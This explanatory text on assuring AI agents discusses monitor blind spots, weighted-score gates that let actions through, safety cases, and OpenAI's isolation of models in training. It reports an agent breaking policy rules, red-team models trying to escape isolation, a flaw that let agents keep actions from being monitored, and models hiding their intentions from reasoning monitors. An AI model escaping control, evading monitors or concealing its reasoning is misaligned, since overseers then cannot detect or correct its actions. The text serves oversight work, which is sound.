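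Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, found gaps of this kind in a set of checks for coding agents. A language model from another vendor wrote new test cases without seeing the checks, and 35 of the 79 cases that the checks should have stopped got through. Combining the checks' results differently could not have stopped these cases, because none of the checks detected the fault.

Huang's ledger lists seven of the 20 rules as established, but only for this test suite. The agent broke each of the other 13 at least once. One of the seven limits the agent to a single tool call per message, and the agent followed it in all 456 runs. Because attempts at the same task are not independent, Huang counts the 114 tasks instead of the 456 runs, which raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 0.66% to about 2.6%. Even the higher bound would apply only to tasks like those in the benchmark.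 The risk that the agent breaks at least one rule in deployment is unaddressed, because no method in the study could bound it.

### When two checkers are one witness

When two methods flag the same run, their agreement is weak evidence that something went wrong if both would make the same mistake. Huang's monitor flagged 161 of the runs that the benchmark's scoring also flagged. If the two methods had been independent and flagged runs just as often, they would have had about 93 flagged runs in common. The overlap was larger because Huang had trained the monitor on the benchmark's scores, so it had learned to predict them.

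The monitor also learned to miss violations that the benchmark does not penalize. In 30 runs, the agent restored a line with an ended contract, which is against the rules. The benchmark rewarded 22 of those runs, and the monitor flagged none of the 30. When Huang trained the same kind of monitor on violations of that rule, it caught 22 of the 30 violations, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false. The original monitor missed these violations mainly because of its training labels rather than its design.

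Huang also had a second program written for the 20 rules, and it gave the same verdict as the first in all 9,120 cases. This is good evidence that neither program has a bug that affects these runs. But both follow the same interpretation of the policy, so their agreement can't show that the interpretation is right.

Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, warns that this problem grows when agents do the engineering. If one model misreads the approval rule and writes the formula, the gate and the tests, all three may contain the same error and the tests will pass. A firm could have a different person write some of the test runs from the original policy without seeing the formula.

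Britto also advises against reducing a body of evidence to a single confidence score too early. Zabolotnii shows that when such a score decides whether an agent may act, it can allow actions that should be blocked. Suppose the firm gives three warning signs the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and blocks an email when the weights of the signs present add up to at least 0.6. If the only warning is a missing approval, with a weight of 0.5, the email goes out. In Zabolotnii's tests on constructed cases, a score with published example weights let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked.

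Lowering the threshold fixes this. Zabolotnii proves that the score and a rule requiring every check to pass block the same actions if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which is 0.2 in the example. This holds when each warning sign is either present or absent and each can occur alone. With the threshold at 0.2, any single warning is enough to block the email, so the firm may as well require every check to pass.

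### Safety cases

A *safety case* combines evidence and keeps the reasoning visible. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies took an interest in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced systems to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal doesn't cover firms that build products on those systems, such as the firm with the document agent, but they could use the same method.

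Zhao and colleagues distinguish such an argument, which the developer makes, from an auditable claim, which an outsider checks against records. The narrower claim can still serve as one step in the argument. A safety case for the document agent might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The gate sends only approved files | A proof (exact claim) | A check that the running gate matches the proof |
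| Files cannot leave by another route | A review of permissions, and a comparison of the gate's log with network records | Evidence about routes that neither covers |
| Partners approve only files that the recipient may have | None | A sample of approvals for someone to review |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A decision by the firm's management | Agreement from clients, who bear part of the risk |

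The proof is the strongest evidence in the table, but it doesn't make up for the lack of evidence that partners read what they approve. Laying out the argument step by step makes such gaps easy to find, but people still have to decide what risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced for its own models. It also describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development: research, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to the public. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Alignment and other controls matter more once the model has wider access. A safety case for training therefore has to argue mainly that the model cannot escape or act unobserved, even if it tries.

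OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. An auditor could check the claim "No model in training reached the internet in October" if OpenAI named the computers the claim covers, the network records that would reveal a connection, and who keeps those records. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of this isolation. An escape would contradict the claim that the isolation works, but failed attempts are evidence only about the methods those models tried.

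Such an argument would have to deal with a weakness that outside reviewers have already found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot review in which two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. While that flaw existed, an absence of alarms was weak evidence that agents had behaved well, for the same reason that the agent's own log could not support the email claim. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so the public evidence for the patches so far comes from OpenAI itself.

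OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still help. As with Huang's monitor and benchmark, this works less well if the layers share a weakness. For example, a model that leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning might mislead both the people who assess its alignment before release and a monitor that reads its reasoning after release. OpenAI evaluates how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which may show how serious this weakness is.

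### What to establish again after a change

As Huang notes, changing any part of an agent or its environment may change its runs, so a claim about the old version doesn't automatically carry over to the new one. But the firm doesn't have to collect all its evidence again after each change, because different pieces of evidence depend on different parts.

| Change to the document agent | What still holds | What the firm must establish again |
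|---|---|---|
| A new language model | The proof about the gate, which allows any output from the model | Test results, learned probabilities and the monitor's error rates |
| An edited prompt | The proof about the gate | The same measurements, since the agent may behave differently |
| A new tool | The proof that the gate itself refuses unapproved files | That files can leave only through the gate, that the log records the new tool's actions, and the test results |
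| A new version of P-7 | Verdicts on emails sent under version 3 | The formula, the gate's program and its proof |
| New software on the mail gateway | Test results on which messages the agent tries to send | That the gateway still records every delivery and computes hashes correctly |

A claim about the past is less fragile than a claim about the future. If the firm replaces the language model on 1 April, that affects whether March's results are a good guide to April, but not whether the agent's emails in March met P-7.

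To apply such a table, the firm has to know what is running. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim "the deployed agent is the one we documented". An auditor checks this by comparing the identifiers in each run's record with the versions in force for the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval gate. NIST's draft documentation guidance covers only models and datasets and leaves whole systems to future work, so a firm that follows it will have no standard place to record a change to its gate.

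Britto proposes that software record which assumptions, tests and proofs each claim depends on. After each change, the software would work out which evidence is out of date and repeat only the checks that produced it. Until those checks pass, the agent would have less authority. For example, it might still prepare a message but need a person to send it. Britto presents this as a research agenda and has not built the system.

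Zabolotnii applies a similar idea to individual approvals. An approval applies only to the versions of the context, rules, components, input and output that the reviewer saw, and it lapses if any of them changes before the agent acts. If a partner approves a draft at 10:00 and the firm updates the policy at 10:05, the agent must ask for approval again before sending the draft at 10:10. This closes one of the gaps between checking and sending, but a firm that changes its rules or software several times a day would have to ask its partners for many approvals twice.

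Formal reassessments usually happen less often. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under this framework, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

Under the AI Act, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, a change made after a system goes on the market is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that planned for regular prompt edits could make one without it counting as a substantial modification. The edit could still change how often the agent tries to send an unapproved file,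 and only new tests or monitoring would reveal that.
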